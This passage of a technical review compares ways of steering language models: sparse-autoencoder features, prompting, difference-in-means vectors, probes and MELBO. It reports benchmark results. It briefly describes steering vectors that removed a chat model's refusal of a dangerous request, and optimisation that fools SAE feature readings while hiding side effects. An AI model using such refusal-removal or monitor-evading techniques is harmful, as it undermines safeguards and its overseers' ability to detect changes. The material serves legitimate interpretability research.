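The overall score is zero if any rating is zero. Suppose the concept is weddings and the instruction asks for help with a tax form. A fluent answer that is only about weddings might be rated 2 for the concept, 0 for the instruction and 2 for fluency. Its overall score would be 0, although its ordinary average is 1.33. An answer with three ratings of 1 scores 1, and an answer rated 2, 1 and 2 scores 1.5.

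The researchers tried 14 strengths for each steering vector, all multiples of the concept's largest activity in a collection of texts. They used five instructions to find the best strength for each concept and another five to score that strength. Prompting and finetuning have no strength to tune in this test. For the prompting baseline, another model wrote a prompt for each concept, and the researchers placed it before the instruction.

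The table below gives the results for layer 20 of Gemma-2-9B. The second column shows how often each method beat the matching SAE feature, counting ties as half, and the third shows how well the method detected the concept in text.

| Method | Steering score, 0 to 2 | Wins against the SAE feature | Detection (AUROC) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 1.075 | 97.6% | 0.940 |
| LoReFT | 0.777 | 88.6% | – |
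| ReFT-r1 | 0.630 | 83.6% | 0.966 |
| LoRA | 0.602 | 79.9% | – |
| Difference in means | 0.322 | 64.3% | 0.955 |
| SAE feature with the matching description | 0.191 | 50.0% | 0.631 |
| SAE feature that best detects the training examples | 0.186 | 48.5% | 0.924 |
| Linear probe | 0.108 | 41.9% | 0.933 |

The AxBench paper's title says "even simple baselines outperform sparse autoencoders", but the size of the gap depends on the baseline. A difference in means beats the SAE feature by 0.13, and prompting beats the difference in means by 0.75, nearly six times as much. At layer 31, the difference in means drops to 0.158, barely above the SAE's 0.140. AxBench therefore gives good reason to replace SAE steering with prompting, but much less reason to replace it with a difference in means.

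Two methods that edit activations did well in AxBench, so it doesn't show that editing activations is a poor way to control a model. LoReFT came second, although Wu and colleagues count it as finetuning, and ReFT-r1 scored slightly above LoRA. Prompting's lead also depends on the model. At layer 10 of Gemma-2-2B, prompting (0.698) and LoReFT (0.701) scored about the same, and ReFT-r1 (0.633) was close behind. The larger model follows instructions much better, but steering vectors gained far less from the extra size.

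Taking concepts from SAE descriptions favors the SAE by guaranteeing a feature for every concept, which a real user can't count on. But it puts the SAE at a disadvantage when a description is wrong about its feature, because the other methods learn to produce whatever the description names. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that the descriptions tend to name single words and miss broader ideas. Arad and colleagues' output-score filter later raised the SAE's average, but it also removed concepts from the test.

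### Good detectors that steer badly

In AxBench, the linear probe has one of the highest detection scores and one of the lowest steering scores. A small example suggests why. Suppose the first entry of an activation holds the concept plus some noise, and the second entry holds only the same noise. Texts with the concept average (1, 0) and texts without it average (0, 0), so the difference in means is (1, 0). The best probe has weights (1, −1). It subtracts the second entry from the first, which cancels the noise and leaves only the concept. Steering with those weights raises the concept but also lowers the second entry, which has nothing to do with the concept.

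Similarly, when Wu and colleagues used the labelled examples to pick the SAE feature that best separates them, the detection score rose from 0.631 to 0.924, but the steering score stayed the same. Better labels alone would therefore not have closed the gap.

In a benchmark from October 2026, probes steered about as well as a difference in means on most tasks and sometimes better, so their low rank in AxBench may partly reflect how Wu and colleagues built the training data.

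### Practical tasks

That benchmark comes from *RealControlBench* (Cai, Hu and colleagues, 2026), which tests whether steering still works when a model has to follow a precise rule, use software tools or solve a problem. The paper tests Qwen3-8B, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Gemma-2-9B-it, and includes an SAE feature only for Gemma.

| Gemma-2-9B-it, % correct | Unsteered | Prompt | Difference in means | Linear probe | SAE feature |
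|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Following a format rule | 0.5 | 89.9 | 33.4 | 30.3 | 19.2 |
| Choosing whether to call a tool | 38.7 | 65.7 | 44.3 | 39.5 | 46.3 |
| Completing a conversation with tools | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.2 | 0.8 | 1.2 |
| Mathematics problems (MATH500) | 50.4 | 47.9 | 50.4 | 51.1 | 49.6 |
| Judging whether an action is safe | 33.8 | 48.9 | 38.4 | 33.8 | 33.8 |

The first row shows the widest gap. To build a vector for lowercase text, for example, Cai and colleagues ran the model on about 1,000 questions with and without "Answer in lowercase" and compared the activations. They then steered the model on new questions that don't mention the rule. Prompting succeeded on 90–96% of questions across the three models, while the best vector for each model succeeded on 28–39%. No vector ever got a model to follow the rule of ending every answer with the exact sentence "Hope this helps!" Adding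 the same vector at every token is badly suited to a rule that applies only at the end and requires particular words in order.

The SAE feature was the best of the activation edits at the first decision about tools, where the model has to call one, ask for missing details or explain that no tool fits. It beat the difference in means by only two points, and prompting beat both by almost 20. In longer conversations, the vectors scored 1.2% and the prompt 1.0%, a difference of only one conversation out of 600. The gap was larger on Llama, where the best vector completed 42 conversations and the prompt 28.

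Mathematics is the clearest case against relying on prompts. On Qwen3-8B, a linear probe raised the number of correct answers from 228 to 236 out of 280, while a prompt lowered it to 222. The gain is small, and the probe used correct solutions written by GPT-5.1, a much stronger model. Still, examples of good reasoning may contain something that nobody has put into words, whereas an instruction to reason well gives the model little it can act on.

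Prompting also did best at shortening the model's reasoning. It cut the length by 30–42% and lowered accuracy by 3–5 points. The difference in means cut the length by 19% on Llama but lowered accuracy from 51% to 31%. On the other two models it had almost no effect on length.

### Which activations to average

Steering with a difference in means can work much better than AxBench suggests. In *Where Steering Signals Come From*, Ye, Ran and colleagues (2026) varied the texts and token positions that supply the activations and kept the rest of the procedure the same. They steered three chat models towards 20 targets, including mentioning dogs, sounding angry, refusing every request and giving absurd answers. An answer counted as a success if a judge model found that it showed the target behaviour and was readable.

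The usual method collects texts that already show the behaviour. Ye and colleagues found that reading the activation just before the behaviour begins works better. Using a difference in means on Gemma-2-9B-IT, they got a success rate of 0.767 from the last token of a prompt that asks for the behaviour, compared with 0.324 from finished answers averaged over all tokens. Just before the model writes "dog", its activations must contain whatever makes it write the word. Afterwards, they record that a dog has appeared, but they may not contain anything that would make the model mention one again.

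AxBench averages activations over instructions that don't ask for the concept and responses that already contain it. Of the activation sources that Ye and colleagues tested, this mix is most like finished answers, which gave difference in means its lowest average score. The method's AxBench score of 0.322 may therefore understate how well it can steer. Rerunning the benchmark with activations from just before the answer would take little computation, because it needs no new dictionary.

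The researchers also steered with SAE features. They tried each feature that was active across the source texts and kept the best, which resembles choosing features by their output.

| Gemma-2-9B-IT, success rate | Difference in means, same source | SAE feature, same source | Difference in means, best source | SAE feature, best source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Persona or style | 0.934 | 0.833 | 0.969 | 0.864 |
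| Mentioning an object or topic | 0.709 | 0.761 | 0.847 | 0.785 |
| Absurd answers | 0.886 | 0.629 | 0.971 | 0.629 |
| Refusing every request | 0.537 | 0.588 | 0.625 | 0.588 |

When both methods use the last token of the prompt as the source, the SAE feature does better on topics and refusal. A topic such as coffee often has its own feature, while giving absurd answers probably doesn't. But when each method uses its best source, the difference in means does better in all four rows. Its lead on refusal is only three of 80 questions, and picking the best source on the test questions inflates both methods' scores. Still, the choice of source changed the average score for the difference in means by 0.44, while replacing the difference in means with an SAE feature at the same source changed the score by less than 0.07.

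Ye and colleagues then improved the method with tail subtraction, which uses pairs of prompts. To build a vector for dogs, the first prompt contains an instruction to mention dogs, three example answers, a new question, and the start of an answer that breaks off at "with my". The second prompt contains only the question and the unfinished answer. Subtracting the second prompt's activation from the first's removes the effect of the question and the unfinished answer, and averaging the differences over such pairs gives the vector. Tail subtraction raised the success rate of an ordinary difference in means from 0.60 to 0.86 on Gemma, from 0.35 to 0.55 on Llama and from 0.58 to 0.73 on Qwen.

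These rates are the best over a grid of layers and strengths, so a user who fixes the settings in advance should expect lower rates. The study also has no prompting baseline. The vector for dogs comes from a prompt that already tells the model to write about dogs, so leaving that prompt in place may be simpler. The vector is more attractive if the behaviour has to persist through a long conversation or despite a user's objections.

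### Diffusion language models

SAE steering's best result against a difference in means comes from diffusion language models, which start from masked or scrambled text and refine all positions together over many steps, instead of writing one token after another. *Steering Without Breaking* (Zhou, Roy and Gangadharaiah, 2026) trained SAEs on four such models and steered the sentiment, topic and style of their text. A classifier measured how strongly the text showed the intended property, and a judge model rated fluency from 1 to 5.

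| Control (%) / fluency | SAE, constant strength | SAE, scheduled strength | Difference in means | Prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MDLM | 89.5 / 2.06 | 89.1 / 2.15 | 69.9 / 1.34 | – |
| SEDD | 97.7 / 2.00 | 89.1 / 2.17 | 97.1 / 2.12 | – |
| LLaDA | 95.0 / 2.56 | 84.8 / 2.97 | 52.8 / 3.41 | 63.6 / 3.15 |
| DREAM | 99.5 / 2.05 | 98.8 / 2.21 | 95.5 / 2.96 | 54.1 / 3.57 |

On MDLM, the SAE gave more control and more fluent text than the difference in means. On LLaDA, it gave far more control but less fluent text. The two methods performed about equally on SEDD. On DREAM, the difference in means seems the better choice, because its control was only 4 points lower and its text was much more readable. Prompting did poorly on both models the researchers could test it on, so its success in AxBench and RealControlBench doesn't extend to every kind of model.

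For the SAE method, Zhou and colleagues find the 20 features that best separate two sets of texts, take the difference in each feature's average activity, and decode the result. This is a difference in means restricted to those features, much like FGAA's target. The results therefore support using a dictionary to filter a contrast between examples, which is different from picking a feature by its description.

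The baseline may also have been at a disadvantage on MDLM. The researchers tried only whole-number strengths from 1 to 20, and the difference in means damaged the text at every one. A strength below 1 might have worked better.

The scheduled version uses the SAE to decide when to steer. On MDLM, half of the rise in topic features happens in the first 2% of the steps, while half of the rise in sentiment features takes 23%. Zhou and colleagues steer hardest while the relevant features are rising. On MDLM, this lowered perplexity from 86 to 60 with almost no loss of control. The same schedule could be applied to a difference-in-means vector, with the SAE used only to measure the timing, but they didn't test this.

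### Searching without a target

All of these controls require someone to say what the model should do. *Mechanistically Eliciting Latent Behaviors in Language Models*, a 2024 post that introduced the method known as MELBO, drops that requirement. It looks for vectors that change the model's later activations as much as possible, then leaves a person to read the steered text and work out what each vector does. For a single prompt, the objective is essentially

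$$\max_{\lVert v\rVert = R}\;\sum_t \big\lVert h_t^{\text{later}}(v) - h_t^{\text{later}}(0)\big\rVert^{p}$$

where $v$ is added at an early layer, $h_t^{\text{later}}$ is the activation at token $t$ in a later layer, and $R$ fixes the vector's length. A larger $p$ concentrates the change on fewer tokens. Gradient ascent from different random starting points finds different vectors, and the search can force each new vector to be orthogonal to the earlier ones.

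For small vectors, the later change is approximately $Jv$, where the matrix $J$ (the Jacobian) describes how each later entry responds to each early one. Suppose $J$ stretches one direction fivefold and halves another. A vector of length 2 changes the later activation by 10 along the first direction and by 1 along the second, so the search favours the first. MELBO is based on the idea that the model probably uses directions with such large effects for their length in its own computation. Random vectors of the same length mostly reword the model's usual answer.

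The vector's length $R$ has to fall in a middle range, because short vectors do nothing and long ones produce gibberish. For most of the examples in the post, some value of $R$ gave fluent and varied text. In one test, 32 vectors came from a single dangerous request that Qwen-14B-Chat normally refuses. Most only reworded the refusal, but two made the model answer as if the request were about a fantasy game, and two removed the refusal altogether. Subtracting one of these last two made the model refuse harmless questions, such as how to tie shoes. In another test, a vector from one arithmetic prompt made Qwen-1.8B-Base work step by step, and its accuracy on other problems of that type rose from 11% to 63%.

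Some follow-up work is encouraging. *ARENA4.0 Capstone*, a week-long replication on Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, trained 128 vectors on the same request and found several with a recognisable effect. In *Behavior Steering via Layer-to-Layer Jacobian Singular Vectors*, Ayyub and Strand (2026) calculated the directions that $J$ stretches most instead of searching for them, which takes about 15 forward passes for each pair of layers. On Qwen3-14B, this method and MELBO steered more strongly than a difference in means across seven tests of risky behaviour, and MELBO had a slight advantage in generated text.

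*Beyond Linear Steering* (2025) describes another relative, deep causal transcoding, which finds many vectors at once by fitting a small network to the later change:

$$\hat\Delta(v) = \sum_{k} a_k\big(e^{\,u_k\cdot v} - 1\big)\,w_k$$

Each $u_k$ is a direction at the early layer, $w_k$ is the change it causes later, and $a_k \ge 0$ sets the size. The learned $u_k$ are the steering vectors. The exponential lets a direction's effect grow faster than its strength, which the matrix $J$ can't represent.

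MELBO is a poor tool for steering a model toward weddings, since nothing in its objective favours that topic. Someone would have to generate text with many vectors and hope that one fits. Orthogonal vectors don't guarantee different behaviours. *I found >800 orthogonal “write code” steering vectors* reports hundreds with very similar effects in one model. MELBO is therefore better compared with SAEs as a way to find out what a model can do. An SAE needs a large body of text and covers what is common in that text. MELBO can start from one prompt and may find behaviour that ordinary text never triggers, but its vectors come without descriptions, and the original post reports that it failed to detect some subtler planted behaviours.

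### Finding concepts and acting on them

*Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns* (Peng et al., 2025), a position paper, argues that many people have drawn the wrong lesson from results like AxBench. It finds that the negative results for SAEs come from tasks where the concept is an input, such as steering and concept detection, while the recent positive results come from tasks where the concept is an output. When the user supplies a concept such as "weddings", a method that learns directly from wedding texts has an obvious advantage. The usual baselines don't apply when a researcher asks what makes a hiring model treat two groups differently, or which statements in medical notes predict an illness, because nobody can collect examples of the answer before knowing what it is.

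Google DeepMind's interpretability team published an influential negative result in a 2025 post. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues trained classifiers to recognise harmful requests from the activations of Gemma 2 9B. They tested the classifiers on new data, including requests disguised with jailbreaks (wordings designed to get past a model's refusals) that were not in the training data. They expected SAE features to do well on this test because a classifier limited to a few meaningful features should be less likely to learn accidental patterns.

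Ordinary linear probes detected harmful intent almost perfectly, even on the new data. A single SAE feature couldn't fit even the training data. About 20 features together could, but they did clearly worse on the new data. Training the SAE further on chat data closed only about half the gap. Linear probes also got worse when given the SAE's reconstruction instead of the original activation, so the SAE had lost some of the information about harmful intent.

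The team deprioritised fundamental SAE research. Smith and colleagues say this experiment alone would not have justified the change, and they point to similar failures elsewhere, including AxBench. They doubt that transcoders and crosscoders will transform the field either, but they expect SAEs to remain helpful for investigating strange behaviour in models.

Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) reached a similar conclusion about classifiers in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* They write in a post about that study, *Takeaways from our recent work on SAE probing*, that SAEs repeatedly looked promising until the team found a strong enough baseline.

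Peng and colleagues' argument is a good reply to much of this, because harmful intent is a known concept with many labelled examples. The DeepMind team even made the kind of discovery they have in mind when SAE features revealed that the harmful and harmless training texts differed in formatting, such as whether they ended in brackets. The team removed these differences before the final comparison, which may have kept the linear probes from learning them.

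The reply is weaker evidence that SAEs are the best tool for discovery. Simpler methods did as well as SAEs when Kantamneni and colleagues looked for misleading patterns and poor-quality data. An SAE also can't reveal a concept it failed to learn. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) trained SAEs on artificial data with known true features, and the SAEs recovered only 9% of them. Features may be easier or harder to recover from real activations, but nobody can run the same check there because the true features are unknown.

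The first term of a feature objective, which raises the wedding feature, is a known-concept task, and prompts and example-based vectors have the advantage there. The second term, which penalises changes in all the other features, is closer to discovery, because the user doesn't know in advance what a vector will disturb. Prompting and a difference in means have no equivalent of this penalty, so an SAE may be most useful in steering for checking vectors made by other methods.

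## Whether feature readings stay reliable under intervention

A feature objective can reward or penalise only the changes that its dictionary measures, and an SAE that describes ordinary text well may still measure the effects of steering badly. The dictionary may lack a feature for the change, the edited activations may be unlike the encoder's training data, or a feature's description may be wrong. A search for a steering vector may also find one that raises the feature reading without changing the behaviour.

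### Missing and split features

Chalnev and colleagues combined three features on Gemma-2-9B to represent London: large cities, cities in general and the United Kingdom. The combination is a loose measure of London. Suppose a text about London raises all three features by 1, a text about Edinburgh raises only the general city and United Kingdom features by 1, and a text about New York raises only the two city features by 1. Adding the readings gives London 3 and the other cities 2 each, so a vector that produces text about Edinburgh scores two-thirds as high as one that produces text about London. Taking the smallest of the three readings in each text would give London 1 and the other cities 0, but only if every feature responds as its description suggests.

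Chalnev and colleagues say a concept may have no feature of its own because the SAE splits it across several features, or because it is rare and appears only in extremely large dictionaries. A larger dictionary helps with rare concepts but can split common ones more finely. *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* (Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen, 2026) cites earlier work that found no set of basic features independent of dictionary size. It also cites a related failure called absorption, in which a feature stays off in some of the texts it should cover. For example, a United Kingdom feature might stay off in texts about London because a London feature is active instead.

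Scoring features one at a time can also miss their combined effect. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen suppressed three features of Qwen3-1.7B-Instruct that respond to philosophy of mind, disclaimers about being an AI, and wonder at the cosmos. Suppressing any one of them left recipes and instructions for changing a tyre intact, but suppressing all three filled some of these texts with placeholder words. A strict check found placeholders in 7 of 72 texts, compared with 6 of 2,400 for random directions that distorted the activations equally. A penalty that treats features separately would rate suppressing all three as about three times as harmful as suppressing one, although suppressing one did no visible harm.

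### How much the dictionary leaves unexplained

The usual measure of coverage is the share of the variance in the activations that the SAE reconstructs. Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, show that this figure can be badly misleading. In many models, a few entries take enormous values at certain tokens, so most of the variance lies along a single direction. An SAE can score almost perfectly by reconstructing that direction and little else. If the direction holds a share $w$ of the variance and the SAE reconstructs it almost exactly, then

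$$\text{unexplained share outside the direction} \approx \frac{\text{total unexplained share}}{1-w}$$

The SAEs that Delisle and Tan trained on Qwen-2.5-7B explained 99.96% of the total variance but missed 33% of the variance outside the dominant direction. Across the models they tested, the SAEs missed 12–33% of that remaining variance. Removing the dominant direction before training and adding it back afterwards cut the error on Qwen by about a third, to roughly 22%, but the other models improved by less than 5%.

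These were fairly small dictionaries, so the exact figures may not apply to the published ones. For the original Gemma Scope dictionaries, which many of the steering experiments on Gemma 2 use, the error outside the dominant direction is only 2–5% larger than the total error. It is about twice as large for the newer Gemma Scope 2. But the total error is considerable. *Resurrecting the Salmon* (2025) found that SAEs trained on text from a single domain explained about 15–20% more variance than Gemma Scope. No SAE can explain more than 100% of the variance, so Gemma Scope must have missed at least 13% in that comparison. Training on the relevant domain is a good remedy when a user knows the subject in advance, but each domain requires a new dictionary.

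Some of the variance that an SAE fails to reconstruct matters to the model's behaviour or to tasks such as detection. For example, Google DeepMind's probes for harmful requests did worse on an SAE's reconstruction than on the original activations. An objective defined on SAE features can't target or penalise anything that exists only in the reconstruction error.

Studies of other kinds of model suggest that reconstruction error is more useful for spotting inputs that a dictionary handles badly than for choosing a dictionary. In an image model, *Beyond Interpretability* (2025) found that steering was less reliable where reconstruction error was high. Turning steering off in those cases prevented much of the harm and kept most of the benefit elsewhere. *A survey detection channel overrides the pixels in an astronomical foundation model* (2026) compared 15 dictionaries and found that reconstruction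 quality did not predict which would steer well.

Delisle and Tan also measured how much the features depend on the random seed used in training. On GPT-2, 47 of the 50 features whose removal most increased the model's prediction loss had no close match in an SAE trained with another seed, compared with about 27 of 50 features chosen at random. The dominant direction causes much of this difference, because each SAE reconstructs it from a different set of features. Removing that direction raised the share of important features that recur across seeds to 73–99.5% in the affected models. In crosscoders, the share rose from 3–4% to 83–93%.

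The two Gemma 2 models were much less affected, and 87% and 92% of their most important features recurred without any correction. But across whole dictionaries, only 44–68% of features recurred even after the correction. Retraining the SAE with another seed would therefore change many of the terms in a penalty that covers every feature.

### Encoding a steering vector

Even a complete dictionary gives poor readings if its encoder receives inputs unlike the activations it was trained on. In *Can sparse autoencoders be used to decompose and interpret steering vectors?*, Mayne, Yang and Mahdi passed a steering vector directly through an encoder. The vector was a difference in means for corrigibility (willingness to accept correction) at layer 14 of the chat version of Gemma-2-2B. They also encoded a vector of zeros, which should activate no features.

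| Feature | Reading for the steering vector | Reading for the zero vector | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4888 | 95.04 | 89.06 | 5.98 |
| 15603 | 36.34 | 35.94 | 0.40 |
| 12695 | 22.64 | below 10.74 | more than 11.9 |
| 7589 | 18.89 | 19.80 | −0.91 |
| 2350 | 11.35 | 10.74 | 0.61 |

The readings are nearly the same because most of each reading comes from the encoder's bias $b_{\mathrm{enc}}$, a constant that the encoder adds regardless of the input. Ordinary activations contain a large component that hardly depends on the text. For feature 4888, this component lowers the pre-activation, and a bias of about 86 offsets it. A steering vector computed as a difference in means lacks this component, but the encoder still adds the bias, so the feature reads 95 even though the vector contributes only about 6.

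A longer vector makes this worse. At ten times the length, the vector would contribute about 60 and the reading would rise to about 149. The feature's average pre-activation on ordinary text is close to zero. Mayne and colleagues found the same two features at the top of the list for all seven behaviours they tested, including flattery, refusal and hallucination.

Subtracting the zero vector's readings corrects for the bias when a feature is above its threshold, and after this correction feature 12695 shows the largest change here. The subtraction can't recover changes in features that read zero both times. This omission is serious because lowering features seems to be about half of what these vectors do. Mayne and colleagues encoded the activations for the wanted and unwanted answers separately. Of the 100 features that differed most between the two, 44 to 58 were more active on the unwanted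 answers, depending on the behaviour.

The encoder can also register a decrease in one feature as an increase in another. Feature 14004 is active on the unwanted answers, so the corrigibility vector pushes against it. Its direction is nearly opposite to that of feature 3517 (cosine similarity −0.82), so the encoder gives 3517 a positive reading even though that feature rarely activates on either kind of answer. Mayne and colleagues suggest that the right interpretation may depend on the prompt. If the activation already contains feature 14004, the vector lowers it; otherwise, the vector may raise 3517. A single list of features may therefore not describe the vector's effect on every prompt.

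Replacing the encoder solves part of the problem. Gradient pursuit, for example, looks for a few decoder directions that add up to the vector, so the bias has no effect, but this alone doesn't settle how to treat negative components. The study's criticism also doesn't fully apply to some methods that use an encoder on an edit, such as Morise, which uses only the change in each feature's pre-activation. The bias cancels in that difference, and decreases remain visible.

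Reading the whole steered activation $h + \alpha v$ also keeps the shared component, but a strong edit can still move it far from ordinary activations. In Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen's comparison with random directions, the edited activations were about 1.5 times their normal length and had a cosine similarity of 0.64 with the originals, an angle of about 50 degrees.

### Reading the text through the unedited model

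SAE-TS avoids both problems by measuring the generated text. The encoder receives complete activations, including their usual shared component. Subtraction comes after encoding, so a feature that becomes less active gets a negative effect. Mayne and colleagues also propose encoding before subtracting for steering vectors made from pairs of prompts, and FGAA does this with example texts.

The main difficulty is generating enough text. Chalnev and colleagues generated 28,672 tokens for each feature's vector, which is a small sample for rare features. A feature active on one token in 10,000 would appear about three times by chance, so even a doubling would be hard to distinguish from noise. Short samples also miss changes that appear only later in a conversation or on a different kind of prompt.

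Averaging over the text also hides some information. An average effect of 0.5 could mean an activity of 50 on 1% of tokens or an activity of 1 on half of them. The first might be a few clear mentions of a wedding, while the second could be a slight shift in almost everything the model writes. Recording the share of active tokens alongside the average would distinguish these cases without generating more text.

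The method can also give poor readings when steering damages the text, because repetitive or broken text produces unusual activations even in an unedited model. Limiting the loss of text quality during measurement, as Chalnev and colleagues did, reduces this problem but doesn't remove it.

### When descriptions mislead

Arad and colleagues compared features and showed that a feature's description can be a poor guide to steering with it. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen found that the effect of a single feature can also change with steering strength. One feature of their Qwen model is most active on disclaimers about being an AI. Before steering, 87.5% of the model's answers to questions about its identity contained such a disclaimer. Amplifying the feature at a strength of 500 made the model adopt the voice of a contemplative philosopher instead, and at 1,000 none of its answers contained a disclaimer.

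Only a minority of the answers at that strength were fully coherent. A feature in Gemma-2-2B-it gave a clearer example: steering against it replaced the disclaimer with a collective "we". Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen then checked the 50 top-ranked Qwen features and found no other coherent change of this kind. They attribute this to damage, because the strengths that changed Qwen's style also degraded its text. Their results are a good reason to test a feature at several strengths, but they give little evidence of how often a feature's effect switches.

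A feature's description sometimes agrees with its effect. *Mechanistic Interpretability for End-to-End Self-Driving* (2026) edited images to turn traffic lights red and to add stop signs or pedestrians. Amplifying the features that responded most to these edits tended to make the driving model brake. This is somewhat similar to the month feature, because braking is what normally follows a red light. A description of what activates a feature may therefore help predict its effect, if the user considers what usually follows the thing described.

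This problem is less serious for SAE-TS, which uses the target feature only to read finished text. But people usually write a feature's description from the texts where it is most active, while the average effect includes weaker activity that may have another meaning. *ADAPT* (Cardoso, Oliveira and Martins, 2026) describes a way to check such a description by searching for new prompts that activate the feature strongly, rather than searching a fixed collection of texts. This can separate things that usually occur together in the collection, such as a subject and the language used to discuss it.

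### Raising the reading without the behaviour

Searching for a vector tests an encoder more severely than measuring the effect of one already chosen. At the edited layer, the vector of a given length that most raises a feature's pre-activation is parallel to the feature's encoder weights $w_j$, not to its decoder direction $d_j$. For example, if $w_j = (1,-1)$ and $d_j = (1,0)$, the search returns a vector parallel to $(1,-1)$.

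| Vector of length one | Rise in the pre-activation | Component along the decoder direction |
|---|---|---|
| Decoder direction, (1, 0) | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Encoder weights, (0.71, −0.71) | 1.41 | 0.71 |

A search would choose the second vector because it raises the reading 41% more than the first, even though its component along the feature's own direction is 29% smaller. The second vector also lowers the second entry of the activation, which may have nothing to do with the feature. For the same reason, a linear probe that detects a concept well can be bad at steering towards it.

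*Evaluating Adversarial Robustness of Concept Representations in Sparse Autoencoders* (Li, Srinivas and colleagues, 2025) tested encoders directly by searching for small changes to a prompt that alter its features. With a dictionary for Gemma-2-9B, changing one token left only about 20–30% of the most active features in place. A change could also nearly double the overlap with the features of an unrelated text. The researchers could also target individual features that differed between the two texts, switching on more than 60% of them and switching off about 90%.

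Across three models and four datasets, linear probes on the model's own activations missed the original subject or sentiment at most 4.5 percentage points more often after the change. This suggests the encoder was less stable than the model. But each probe detected only one broad property, such as whether a request was harmful, so some of the feature changes may have correctly reflected the new token.

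Replacing a word with a synonym, without any adversarial search, reduced the overlap by about 30% but switched none of the selected features on or off. So the overall list of features is somewhat unstable even under ordinary edits, but flipping a chosen feature seems to require a deliberate search. Optimizing a steering vector for a feature objective is such a search, and it can adjust every entry of the vector instead of a single token. There seems to be no published test of how easily an unrestricted search over steering vectors can produce misleading readings from an SAE encoder. *Dreaming Vectors* found one reproducible case in which a search produced misleading answers from an activation oracle, a language model that answers questions about another model's activations.

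Li and colleagues had more success switching features off than on, which matters more for the penalty in a feature objective than for its target. If a vector raises the wedding reading but the model never mentions weddings, the user will soon notice. But if the vector changes the model while keeping unwanted features below their thresholds, the list of side effects won't show the change. In the layer-14 dictionary that Mayne and colleagues used, the thresholds range from 1.12 to 9.86, so an edit could push thousands of features part of the way to their thresholds without adding anything to the penalty.

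Measuring the target feature on the generated text makes a false rise harder to produce, because the model has to write something that activates the feature. But the text doesn't have to be good. Cardoso and colleagues describe an earlier search method whose prompts range from fluent text with low feature activity to broken text with high activity. Similarly, a steered model that keeps repeating "wedding" might get a higher reading than one that describes a ceremony. SAE-TS puts little optimization pressure on the reading, because it calculates its vector in one step from a linear fit. A method that repeatedly adjusted the vector to raise the reading would need a stricter check on the text's quality.

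The number of active features might help show when feature readings have become unreliable. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025) found that images altered to fool a classifier activated more features than the originals. The increase was modest in most layers but reached a factor of 2.8 in the last layer under the stronger of two attacks. If steering has a similar effect, a sudden increase would suggest that the search is exploiting overlaps between features. This check can't work with SAEs that always keep a fixed number of features active.

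### The same risk for probabilities and judges

Objectives based on the model's output can fail in the same way, through vectors that promote particular tokens or reverse every answer, and judge models may give higher scores for irrelevant details such as proper nouns. Simpler automatic checks can fail badly too. When Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen applied standard tests for repetition and length to their steered texts, some sets passed even though their vocabulary was only a third as varied as normal. A text's probability under the original model was no better as a check, because more probable texts tended to show less genuine change of style.

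Still, output objectives make the target behaviour easier to check, because anyone can read the steered text and see whether it is about weddings. Checking an encoder's reading of an internal change requires another measurement method. This advantage is smaller for unwanted changes, because a person can read only the outputs that someone thought to generate.

### Tests that would separate the problems

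Researchers could easily measure how much a missing feature hurts steering on Gemma-2-2B, whose dictionary does have a London feature. They could hide that feature, target a mixture of related ones, and compare the result with the 0.54 that SAE-TS scored on London. Comparing that 0.54 with the 0.31 on the 9B model can't isolate the effect of the missing feature, because the model changed as well as the dictionary.

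To find out how much the encoder's accuracy depends on ordinary inputs, researchers could measure the effects of the same vectors at the edited layer, at a later layer and in the generated text. They could repeat this over a range of strengths, recording the reconstruction error each time, to see where the readings begin to disagree. To test the feature descriptions, people who have not seen the list of features could describe how the same steered texts differ from the unsteered ones, and others could then judge how well these accounts match the list.

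Testing whether a feature reading stays reliable under optimisation pressure requires a second dictionary, trained with a different seed and not used in the search. The target must be a feature that both dictionaries learn. If the first encoder's reading keeps rising while the matching feature in the second dictionary and blind ratings of the text level off, the search is exploiting the encoder. The experiment also needs several seeds, because in the astronomy study the differences between seeds were larger than the effect that a comparison of dictionaries would be meant to detect.

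## Side effects on the rest of the model's behaviour

Many features can change without affecting what the model writes, so a smaller change in features doesn't always mean fewer side effects. Even if the features were measured perfectly, only tests of behaviour could show whether penalising changes in them reduces side effects.

### Ways to measure a side effect

Perplexity is the easiest measure to compute. It is the exponential of the steered model's prediction loss on ordinary text, so the damage limit in SAE-TS, a rise of 0.5 in that loss, multiplies perplexity by about 1.65. Some of the rise may reflect successful steering, since a model steered toward weddings will be worse at predicting a text about tax law. Other studies measure how unusual the steered model's output is by computing its perplexity under the original model. Repetitive text can score well on this measure because repeated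 words are easy to predict.

One benchmark can miss damage that another reveals. In *When Are Sparse Feature Interventions Actually Localized?*, Luo, Liang and Xuan (2026) switched off 1,600 random SAE features in Gemma-2-9B-it. Accuracy on MMLU barely changed (69% to 68%), but accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, fell from 70% to 38%. GSM8K problems take several steps, and a mistake in any of them can make the answer wrong. The benchmarks used to test FGAA were all multiple-choice, so they could have missed a loss like this.

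Researchers can also test unrelated behaviours, such as refusing harmless requests or relying on stereotypes, or read the other features with an SAE. Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Does Steering Break Your Model?*, combine eleven measures of ability and behaviour into one number:

$$\text{composite side effect} = \frac{1}{11}\sum_{j=1}^{11}\frac{\text{loss on measure } j}{s_j}$$

Here $s_j$ is the measure's range, which is 2 for ratings from 0 to 2 and 1 for accuracies and rates. The measures cover fluency, relevance to the instruction, several exams, social bias, truthfulness and refusals. The average is convenient but can hide serious damage. If MMLU accuracy fell from 70% to 25%, the level expected from guessing, the composite would rise by only 0.45/11, or about 0.04, and an improvement on another measure could cancel that rise. Yang and colleagues found that weak steering sometimes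 improved unrelated measures, and that reversing the vector removed or reversed the gains.

### Comparing at equal success

Comparing the side effects of two vectors at equal strength, as in the exam tests of FGAA, can rank the vectors in the wrong order. The invented figures below are for two vectors that make a model write about weddings.

| Strength | Vector A: texts about weddings | Vector A: exam points lost | Vector B: texts about weddings | Vector B: exam points lost |
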